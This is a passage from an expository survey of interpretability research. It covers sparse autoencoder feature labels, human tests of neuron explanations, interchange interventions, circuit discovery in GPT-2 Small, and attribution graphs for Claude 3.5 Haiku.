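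Recording the location solves only part of the problem. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 places, an average of between five and six per place. All ten features labelled "she" are in the same place, and so are all nine labelled "he". The annotators also noted differences that the labels omit. For example, one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra, while others predict words such as "are" and "were". This ambiguity matters little to someone who wants to know roughly what a layer represents. But anyone who claims that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" to choose a verb needs to specify which feature they mean, and its dictionary entry number does that better than the label.

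### Whether explanations help people predict activations

If a label or picture explains what activates a neuron, people who have seen it should predict the neuron's activations better than people who haven't. Researchers tested this on image networks before language models wrote labels. A popular way to explain a unit in those networks was feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates the unit as strongly as possible. Many researchers believed these images isolated the cause of the unit's activity.

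*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 323 people recruited online. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a plain square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Some also saw nine feature visualisations of the unit as a guide, some saw other kinds of images, and some had no guide.

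| Guide | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the unit | 67% |
| A mixture of both | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66% |
| No guide | 60% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent. The visualisations raised scores by about seven points, and ordinary photographs helped just as much. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 percent without any guide. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the public, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The squares were all the same size and often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered. Results also varied widely between units, and a few units were easy to predict.

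Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested written labels in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They objected that earlier human studies had mostly checked whether a label fitted the images that activated a neuron most strongly, which can't show whether other images that fit the label also activate the neuron. They had people mark which images contained the concept in the label, then estimated the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activations across the whole set of images. The study covered five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image networks.

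The average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. The best method was the only one of the five designed to fit the full range of activations. Two newer methods that used language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because the newer methods focused on the strongest activations.

Human error accounts for some of the low scores. The participants marked about 13 percent of images wrongly. At that rate, a rare concept that appears in 1 percent of images gets about 15 false marks for every correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the effect of these errors by combining two people's answers with an estimate of how likely the concept was to appear in each image. They also suggest that language models' labels might do better on SAE features, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do.

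## Whether labelled parts have the effects their labels suggest

A part of a network can respond perfectly to something yet have no effect on the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden activations, multiplies each by an outgoing weight and adds the results.

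| Unit | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | x | 1 | x |

The output always equals the input. Units A and C have identical activations, so any method that labels units by their activations will give them the same label and the same score. But C passes the whole input to the output, while A has no effect on the output. B is never active, so such a method would not label it, even though activating it would change the output.

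Real networks have room for a lot of information that they never use. In GPT-2 Small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write into a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the rest of the model. Because training penalises only wrong outputs, it does little to remove a concept from those directions.

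### Testing the GPT-2 XL labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the labels OpenAI had published for GPT-2 XL four months earlier. Their observational mode checks when a neuron is active, and their intervention mode checks whether the model uses the neuron to handle the concept in its label.

In the observational mode, Huang and colleagues treated a label as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the label describes and on nothing else. To give the labels a good chance, they drew 300 at random from those that OpenAI's method had scored at 0.8 or higher (about 1,700 by their count). For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence around each one. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fitted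 the label. They checked the results by hand and removed faulty or ambiguous sentences.

On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the strings that fitted their labels, but the labels fitted only 50 percent of the strings that activated their neurons, even though these were among the best labels in the catalogue. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.56 out of 1. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the labels did contain real information about their neurons.

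Some of the mistakes were systematic. A neuron labelled as responding to small or minor changes was about as active on words for big or major ones. Another, labelled "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on".

For the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues needed tasks that depended on a concept and that GPT-2 XL already did correctly. For example, the model continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Suppose a neuron has the label "years". Researchers can record its activation while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", then copy that activation into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the rest of the model gets the year from this neuron, the answer should change to 2001.

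Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron had this kind of effect, so they changed neurons in groups. They wrote two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, places, people's names, time expressions and plurals. Labels about these concepts made up 27 percent of the catalogue. The researchers ranked the neurons in three ways: by how well their labels fitted the concept, by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts, and at random. They then patched the top 1 percent of each ranking, the top 6 percent, and so on up to every neuron.

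On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by their activations had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons ranked by activation accounted for 80 percent of the whole layer's effect. The labels beat chance only on numbers, where they still did far worse than the activations.

GPT-2 XL therefore does use some of its neurons for these concepts, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones. Using the catalogue to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing them at random. The result covers only the neurons of one old model. Huang and colleagues also grouped labels broadly, and a neuron that had no effect on converting miles to kilometres might still matter for some other task with numbers. They accept that a neuron's failure on one task only weakens the case for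 its label.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Copying an activation from one run into another is more informative than removing it, because a theory of how the network works predicts exactly what the new output should be. Researchers call this form of activation patching an interchange intervention. Let M(b) be the network's output on a base input b, and let a(s) be the activation of some part a on a source input s. The output on b, with the part held at its value from s, is:

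M[a ← a(s)](b)

Now suppose the researchers think that the network follows an algorithm A, which computes an intermediate quantity v. They can make the same swap in the algorithm. If the part plays the role of v, then for every pair of inputs:

M[a ← a(s)](b) = A[v ← v(s)](b)

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each intermediate quantity in the algorithm has its own part of the network, and the outputs match for every swap and combination of swaps. In practice, researchers try many pairs of inputs and report the share of outputs that match, called the interchange intervention accuracy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller definition and tests it on a task that makes a good example.

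The network receives four items and has to output "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible algorithm computes whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and outputs "yes" if the two results agree.

| Input | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A B C | yes | no | no |
| Source: D E F F | no | yes | no |
| Base, with the left result from the source | no | no | yes |

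Suppose we think a certain neuron stores the result for the left pair. If so, copying its activation from the source input into the base input should change the network's answer from "no" to "yes", even though "no" is the correct answer to both inputs. If the neuron instead stored the network's final answer, the copy would leave the answer at "no". An ablation could not separate these hypotheses so cleanly, because removing either kind of neuron might make the network give wrong answers.

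The quantity v may lie along a direction in the activations rather than in a single neuron. In that case, researchers use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to rewrite the activations in new coordinates. They swap one or a few coordinates, then apply the inverse of φ to convert the result back to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains φ to maximize interchange accuracy and usually allows φ only to rotate or reflect the activations.

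### Patches that work through an unused pathway

A search for directions that change the output can find one that the network never uses. In the three-unit network, an input of 2 gives units A, B and C the activations (2, 0, 2), and an input of 6 gives them (6, 0, 6). Patching from 6 into 2 along the direction halfway between A and B, which is (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1, adds (2, 2, 0). The activations become (4, 2, 2), and the output is 0×4 + 2×2 + 1×2 = 6.

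By the definition above, this is a perfect interchange, since the network acts exactly as if its input had been 6. But C, which normally carries the input, is still 2. The patch worked because A differs between the two inputs and B is connected to the output, although neither affects the output when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John arrived, John gave a drink to", which the model continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced how the model's attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and had found that the neurons in layer 8 contribute little. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in those neurons' activations that seemed to carry the position. Makelov and colleagues measured the model's preference for the correct name as the difference between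 the two names' logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. Patching the direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders reduced this preference by 46.7 percent on average, but patching all of the layer's neurons at once increased it by 8 percent.

They then removed the part of the direction that nothing later in the model can read. That part cannot affect the output by itself, so removing it should make little difference if the model really uses the direction. Instead, the effect fell from 46.7 percent to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the preference by 140.7 percent before the removal, which means that the model came to favour the wrong name on average, and by 127.5 percent afterwards.

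There are reasonable objections to calling the layer 8 result an illusion. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Wu and colleagues replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that in the three-unit network, the difference between a real and an illusory direction depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the three units would swap their roles. In GPT-2 Small, however, the rotation would have to mix a layer's neurons with the residual stream that runs past them, and these are physically separate parts of the model. It is also possible that layer 8 really carries the position along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because the same would then have to be true of nearly every such layer between two parts that communicate.

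An effect larger than that of patching the whole layer is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove there is a problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that the validated direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than patching the full residual stream, which reduced the preference by 123.6 percent.

SAE features should be less prone to this problem, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, not to change a particular answer. But someone who tests a million features and keeps the one with the biggest effect is again searching for effects.

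### Maps that can match any algorithm

Limiting φ to rotations and reflections matters because without some such limit, an interchange test can confirm any theory of how the network does its task. Sutter and colleagues prove that every algorithm for the task then has an alignment map that makes it match the network perfectly. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can, that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each output. It also assumes that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers and that the network solves the task.

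Each input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map φ can identify the input from them and translate each swap into whatever activations produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researchers wanted to find in the network.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and finding one could have been impractical. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, using a task like the one with Mary and John. The two smallest models cannot do this task even after full training. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100 percent on models whose weights were still random. On the task with two pairs of items, the most flexible map scored over 80 percent on a random network. However, one algorithm for that task stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map,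 perhaps because even the flexible ones were too small.

A map limited to rotations and reflections gave more plausible results on the largest Pythia model, where its accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Ablating or steering an SAE feature also moves activations along a straight line, so the theorem does not undermine those tests. But it does mean that the tests assume, rather than establish, that networks store concepts as directions.

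### What happens when researchers ablate SAE features

The simplest labels to test are those of features that respond to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six models for ones of this kind. They ablated each one they found wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's logit for that word. For comparison, they ablated random features with similar activation strengths.

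The tests covered 208 layers, counting a layer twice if it was tested with two sets of SAEs. In 178 of them, ablating the single-word features lowered the logit for the word significantly more than ablating the other features did, after correction for the number of tests. Features in late layers mostly affected the output directly, while ablating those in early layers disrupted later layers more.

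Most of the individual effects were small. Features for ordinary nouns made up 52 percent of those ablated, and removing one lowered its word's logit by 0.06 on average. That reduces the word's odds by about 6 percent if the other logits stay the same. Only 13 percent of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Removing a number feature had a much larger effect, lowering the logit by 0.52 on average, which reduces the odds by about 40 percent. So the effects are usually in the direction the labels suggest, but removing many of these features would make no noticeable difference.

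Liu and Deng found much larger effects by choosing features differently. They used only the model's weights, not any text, to work out which words each feature would make more likely, and kept the features whose words belonged together, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified. They then ablated samples of 100 such features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, testing each feature on the text that activated it most strongly. Ablating the feature changed the logit for its main word more than ablating a matched feature did in 88 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the sample. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features.

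The two studies' results differ partly because they used different texts. Cho and colleagues averaged over all the texts that activated a feature, while Liu and Deng used only the one that activated it most strongly. But Liu and Deng's result also shows that researchers can accurately predict some features' effects from those features' connections to the output.

A feature's importance also seems to depend on which SAE found it. With the Llama Scope SAEs, the word kept roughly the same rank among the model's predictions, as read at the same layer, after 96 to 98 percent of ablations, which suggests that other features compensated. For most of the SAEs on Gemma models, the figure was between 62 and 71 percent. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the developers trained the SAEs, but the models could be partly responsible, since the Llama Scope results all come from Llama-based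 models. A fairer comparison matched 627 features by word across two families of SAEs on the same Gemma models. Ablating one family's features also did more damage than ablating the other's in that comparison.

### Why correlations cannot settle a feature's effect

People who want to change a model's behaviour often look for features whose activations correlate with it, then steer or ablate those features. But a feature can correlate with a behaviour without affecting it. In the three-unit network, units A and C always have equal activations, so both correlate equally with the output, but only C affects it.

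In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. Suppose an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on the available texts. No statistical analysis of activations and outputs on those texts can then determine whether the intervention has a positive effect, a negative effect or none.

Researchers who have the model's weights can also estimate the effect of changing a part by calculating the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes, and multiplying it by the change they plan to make. This takes one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation that developers use in training.

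Guo and colleagues compared this gradient method with a linear probe, which predicts an intervention's effect from the correlation between activations and outputs. They used SAEs for four models and prompts from eleven tasks, including naming capitals and adding numbers. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. The probe was right in 17 to 35 percent, which is worse than chance, mainly because it often predicted no effect. It read only the last token of each prompt, so it missed features that were active only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted those cases as wrong.

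In one example, which the researchers chose after seeing the overall results, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Ablating the feature that a correlational method ranked first hardly changed this probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Someone who had labelled the latter feature from the ranking might well have expected removing it to make "Turkish" less likely.

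Correlations are still useful for finding candidates. The neurons that Huang and colleagues picked by correlation had large effects as a group. Gradients describe small changes, so they can be inaccurate for large ones. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their maximum activation, the real effect usually differed from the gradient estimate by more than half the estimate's size. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used even stronger steering, at ten times the maximum.

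Research papers often word their claims more strongly than these methods support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association means that two things occur together. An intervention claim describes what happens on average when someone changes one of them. A counterfactual claim describes what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. A good detection score for a label supports a claim of association, but "This feature represents honesty" can also be read as the stronger claim that the model relies on the feature when it is being honest.

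In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 percent used language that could imply a stronger claim than the method supported. The share fell to 47 percent when they didn't count phrases that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the coding and agreed with one another only moderately. The study measured how readers could interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable. Many researchers who write "encodes" mean only that a probe can read the information, but others may take the word as grounds for editing the model.

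### An atlas of features for cell biology

It is hard to say what the correct features of a language model would be. The features of cell models are easier to check because biologists already know a lot about genes. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. Both models learned from data on gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells, and they process genes somewhat as a language model processes words.

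The resulting catalogue contained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and checked whether they overlapped with known gene groups in five databases. About 52 percent of the Geneformer features and 31 percent of the scGPT features matched at least one group, such as genes involved in cell division or DNA repair.

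Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-labelled features in one Geneformer layer. If a label described its feature's role, removing the feature should mainly disturb the model's predictions for genes in the matching group. For the median feature, the disturbance was 2.36 times as large for those genes as for others, and for the most specific feature it was 114.5 times as large. Many of the labels therefore described effects as well as activations. The same test on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, which indicates no specificity. But that experiment used the same dummy value for every gene's activity because nobody had saved the original values. It therefore probably understates how specific the features are.

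In a harder test, Kendiukhov checked whether the features reflected which genes control which others. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of particular target genes. Kendiukhov used data from experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time in living cells, and fed the resulting gene activity to Geneformer. Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the features that changed matched the factor's known targets for only three of 48 transcription factors. That is 6.2 percent, below the 30 percent threshold Kendiukhov had set for success.

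The SAEs might have caused this result, since they were trained on only one type of cell. Kendiukhov trained new ones on blood, kidney and lung cells as well, and the number rose to five out of 48. Five factors had improved and three had got worse, so the rise looks like chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in what Geneformer learned. The model learned which genes tend to be active together, and its training never required it to learn which genes control which.

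That explanation is plausible, and an earlier study of the models' attention heads also supported it, but it is not quite proven. The new SAEs had the same design as the old ones, and the database of known targets is incomplete, which would lower the score of even a perfect model. If the explanation is right, better labels would not help, because an accurate catalogue of a model's features cannot contain information that the model lacks. A feature labelled "DNA repair" may do just what its label suggests in a model that encodes no information about what controls DNA repair.

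It is also unclear whether the labelled features in this catalogue are the ones that matter. An earlier attempt to trace connections between features followed only 30 per layer, chosen because they had the most biological labels. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) instead traced every active feature in one layer of Geneformer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, an informal account of this work, reports that eight of the 20 most connected features had no label, and argues that the most important features are disproportionately unlabelled. The count does not support this, because 48 percent of the features in that layer have no label in the original catalogue, so eight out of 20 is about what we would expect by chance. Still, someone who studied only labelled features would have missed those eight.

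The author is more optimistic about the catalogues as a whole, partly because of a steering experiment in which amplifying certain late-layer features moved the model's representation of a cell towards a more mature state. Earlier work had shown only a correlation between such features and maturity.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention may put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and the network's response to that state may reveal little about how it normally works. This can happen even when the change is small. In the three-unit network, the misleading patch changed the activations by only half the distance between the two real inputs, but it activated unit B, which no input does. *Whose Effect Is It?* makes the same point about learned patches in general, and distinguishes harmless unnatural activations, which don't change behaviour, from those that activate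 a hidden pathway.

It is also hard to know which activations are natural. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which activations varied across their prompts. However, they compared prompts in groups of at most 11, which can cover no more than ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. Other texts might well cover more. Copying an activation from a real run is usually safer than amplifying a feature to several times its maximum, though the copied value can still be inconsistent with the other activations in the run that receives it.

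Backup components can cause the opposite mistake, where an ablation shows no effect even though the model was relying on the ablated part. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that when they disabled one part of a language model, later parts that normally did little could take over its function. The high recovery rates for Llama Scope features may reflect something similar within a single layer.

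Suppose that either of two features is enough to make a chatbot recommend an ambulance. Ablating either one alone would not change how often the chatbot does so in emergencies, and we might wrongly conclude that both labels were incorrect. Ablating both together would reveal the mistake, but only if we thought to test that pair. Copying one of the features into a conversation about a haircut might reveal it sooner, because the chatbot would start recommending an ambulance.

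## When a circuit diagram explains a behaviour

A label describes one part of a network, while a circuit diagram uses arrows to show how several parts produce a behaviour together. But researchers can draw arrows for connections the network doesn't use, or miss half of the parts involved, so they need to test the diagram separately from the labels.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

Researchers start with a narrow task and a score for how well the model does it. They ablate or patch parts of the model to see which ones change the score, then trace which earlier parts those depend on. This gives them a candidate circuit, which they test by ablating everything else and running the model again.

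*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets three standards for a circuit. F(M) is the full model's average score on the task, and F(C) is the score when only the circuit C is working normally.

- *Faithfulness:* the circuit does the task about as well as the full model, so F(C) is close to F(M).
- *Completeness:* the circuit includes every part that the model uses for the task. To check this, researchers choose a group of parts in the circuit, K, and remove it from both the circuit and the full model. The two scores should stay close to each other whichever group they choose.
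- *Minimality:* the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each part, there must be some group K such that removing the part as well as K noticeably changes the circuit's score.

The chatbot with two features that can each trigger the ambulance advice shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose the score for giving the advice is 4 if at least one feature works and 0 if neither does. A circuit that contains only the first feature scores 4, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that feature from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's score falls to 0 while the model's stays at 4, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both features passes this test. It is also minimal, because once either feature is gone, removing the other lowers the score to 0.

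### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John arrived, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. The score averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

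They worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. To test whether a head affects the output directly, they replaced only what it sends there, using its activation from a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the head mattered. They then patched what earlier heads send to the important ones, and so on towards the start of the model. They found seven classes of attention heads this way.

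| Class | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and pass on where |
| Induction heads | Do the same job, using the previous token heads' records |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
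| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Push against the name they attend to, which makes the model less confident |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18 percent. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1 percent because they count combinations of a head and a token position.

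With the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's score. Every part passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1 percent. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random groups of heads, or a whole class at a time, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. But when they searched for groups whose removal would make the two scores differ, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score. Most of these groups mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

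A circuit can look complete even when it leaves out the backup heads. Removing all three name movers lowered the score by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score. This made it more faithful than the final circuit, but removing parts showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model err. The heads detect a repeated name, so the researchers added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeated "John" again. The circuit therefore led to a correct prediction about an unfamiliar kind of input, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without it.

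### What the circuit leaves out

The 26 heads rely on the model's neurons, all of which Wang and colleagues left working when they ablated attention heads. When they removed the neurons in every layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore leaves a large part of how the model gets from the sentence to the answer unexplained.

A circuit diagram's contents also depend on the type of ablation. Suppose a head has an activation of 5 whichever names fill the templates, and this activation makes the model continue with a name rather than another kind of word. Replacing the activation with its average leaves it at 5, so the head seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero stops the model from naming anyone, which makes the head seem essential. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names, so their circuit explains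 why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name. They rejected zero ablation because its results were noisy and because later parts of the model may rely on an activation's typical value.

Later research has found the same sensitivity elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which circuits changed with minor experimental choices and often failed to generalise to new inputs. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out a further problem with existing automatic methods for finding circuits, which assume that a circuit is the same at every token position, whereas the heads that Wang and colleagues found act at particular words.

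The task involves more than the score measures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported 79.7 percent accuracy for GPT-2 Small, probably because the model had to rank the right name above every other word, not just above the other name. A circuit that explains the model's average preference between two names may not explain why it fails the full task.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. Researchers first state a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit computes and which facts about the input it depends on. They then replace each part's activation with one from another text that shares those facts. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get activations from random texts. They make all the replacements at once, and if the hypothesis is right, the model's average score should hardly change. Suppose we claim that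 the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. We should then be able to use their activations from a sentence about Tom and Anna, as long as the repeated name is in the same position. This would probably lower the score, because Wang and colleagues found that the heads also pass on which name it is, though the position matters more. Removing everything outside the circuit would not reveal the mistake, because it tests which parts matter and not what they compute.

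### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues explained attention heads but not neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's models and explained what the neurons do in terms of features. They took as given the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder has features like an SAE's, but uses them to predict what a layer's neurons will add to the residual stream. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

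Putting these features in place of the neurons gives a *replacement model*. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence.)

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then corrected the replacement model. They ran the original model on the prompt, copied its attention patterns, and added back whatever the features had failed to rebuild at each layer. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two use the same steps.

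An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the corrected model's computation. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. An arrow from one feature to another has a weight equal to the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 2 and an error node contributes 1, "say Austin" receives 6, and we can't explain one sixth of it. No arrows lead into an error node, so we can't trace its contribution back any further. In one example graph, only 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt.

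The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential nodes, typically about 90 percent of the total, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group similar ones by hand and draw a much simpler diagram of the groups.

Finally, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model to see whether the other groups and the output change as the diagram predicts. Across many pairs of features, the diagram's estimate of how much one influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of ablating the first. But the corrected model's response to a change became less and less like the original's over successive layers.

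Larger dictionaries did better on the usual measures, with lower reconstruction error and better label scores, but the connections between their features were a slightly less accurate guide to the model.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most people add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately.

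On one route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which favours answers ending in 5. On another, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a sum of about 92. Later features combine the two results to produce 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The combination feature is necessary because each feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature reads two numbers directly and should be active whenever they add up to 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs use the same four inputs. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature will also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. A model therefore needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular combinations of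 digits.

Interventions mostly supported the diagram. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for numbers ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. The size route hardly changed. But reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 produced 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. The evidence for two routes is good, but the diagram doesn't yet predict every answer.

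Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to many other behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimated that it gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they say that even those diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

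### From one prompt to a behaviour

The graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show how Claude adds 48 and 27. Other features may be active, and the attention patterns and error nodes will be different. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why they change, and this can hide an important step. When the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where the model attends.

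The researchers got closer to a general account of addition by giving Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each pair of features, they calculated the part of the connection that doesn't depend on the prompt. Across a whole model, these connections can be misleading, since two features may be strongly connected but never active together. Restricting the analysis to features that were active on at least ten of the sums removed many of the misleading connections. Most of those that remained made sense and followed the same pattern as the graph for 36 + 59. But every prompt had the same format, so Claude might use other steps for a sum in a story.

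A circuit diagram that explains how Claude wrote one poem may not explain how it writes others. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" at the line break changed the word Claude was likely to end on, so Claude had planned its rhyme. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words. We can't determine which from one graph, so we know that Claude plans its rhymes in some poems, but not whether it does so in general.

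### How many circuits fit the same network

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all such circuits in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

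They first tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still did the task perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps, such as "and" and "or", that matched its neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could be carrying out their steps. They found 159 such places, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms fitted the network.

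The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone had 3,209 working circuits.

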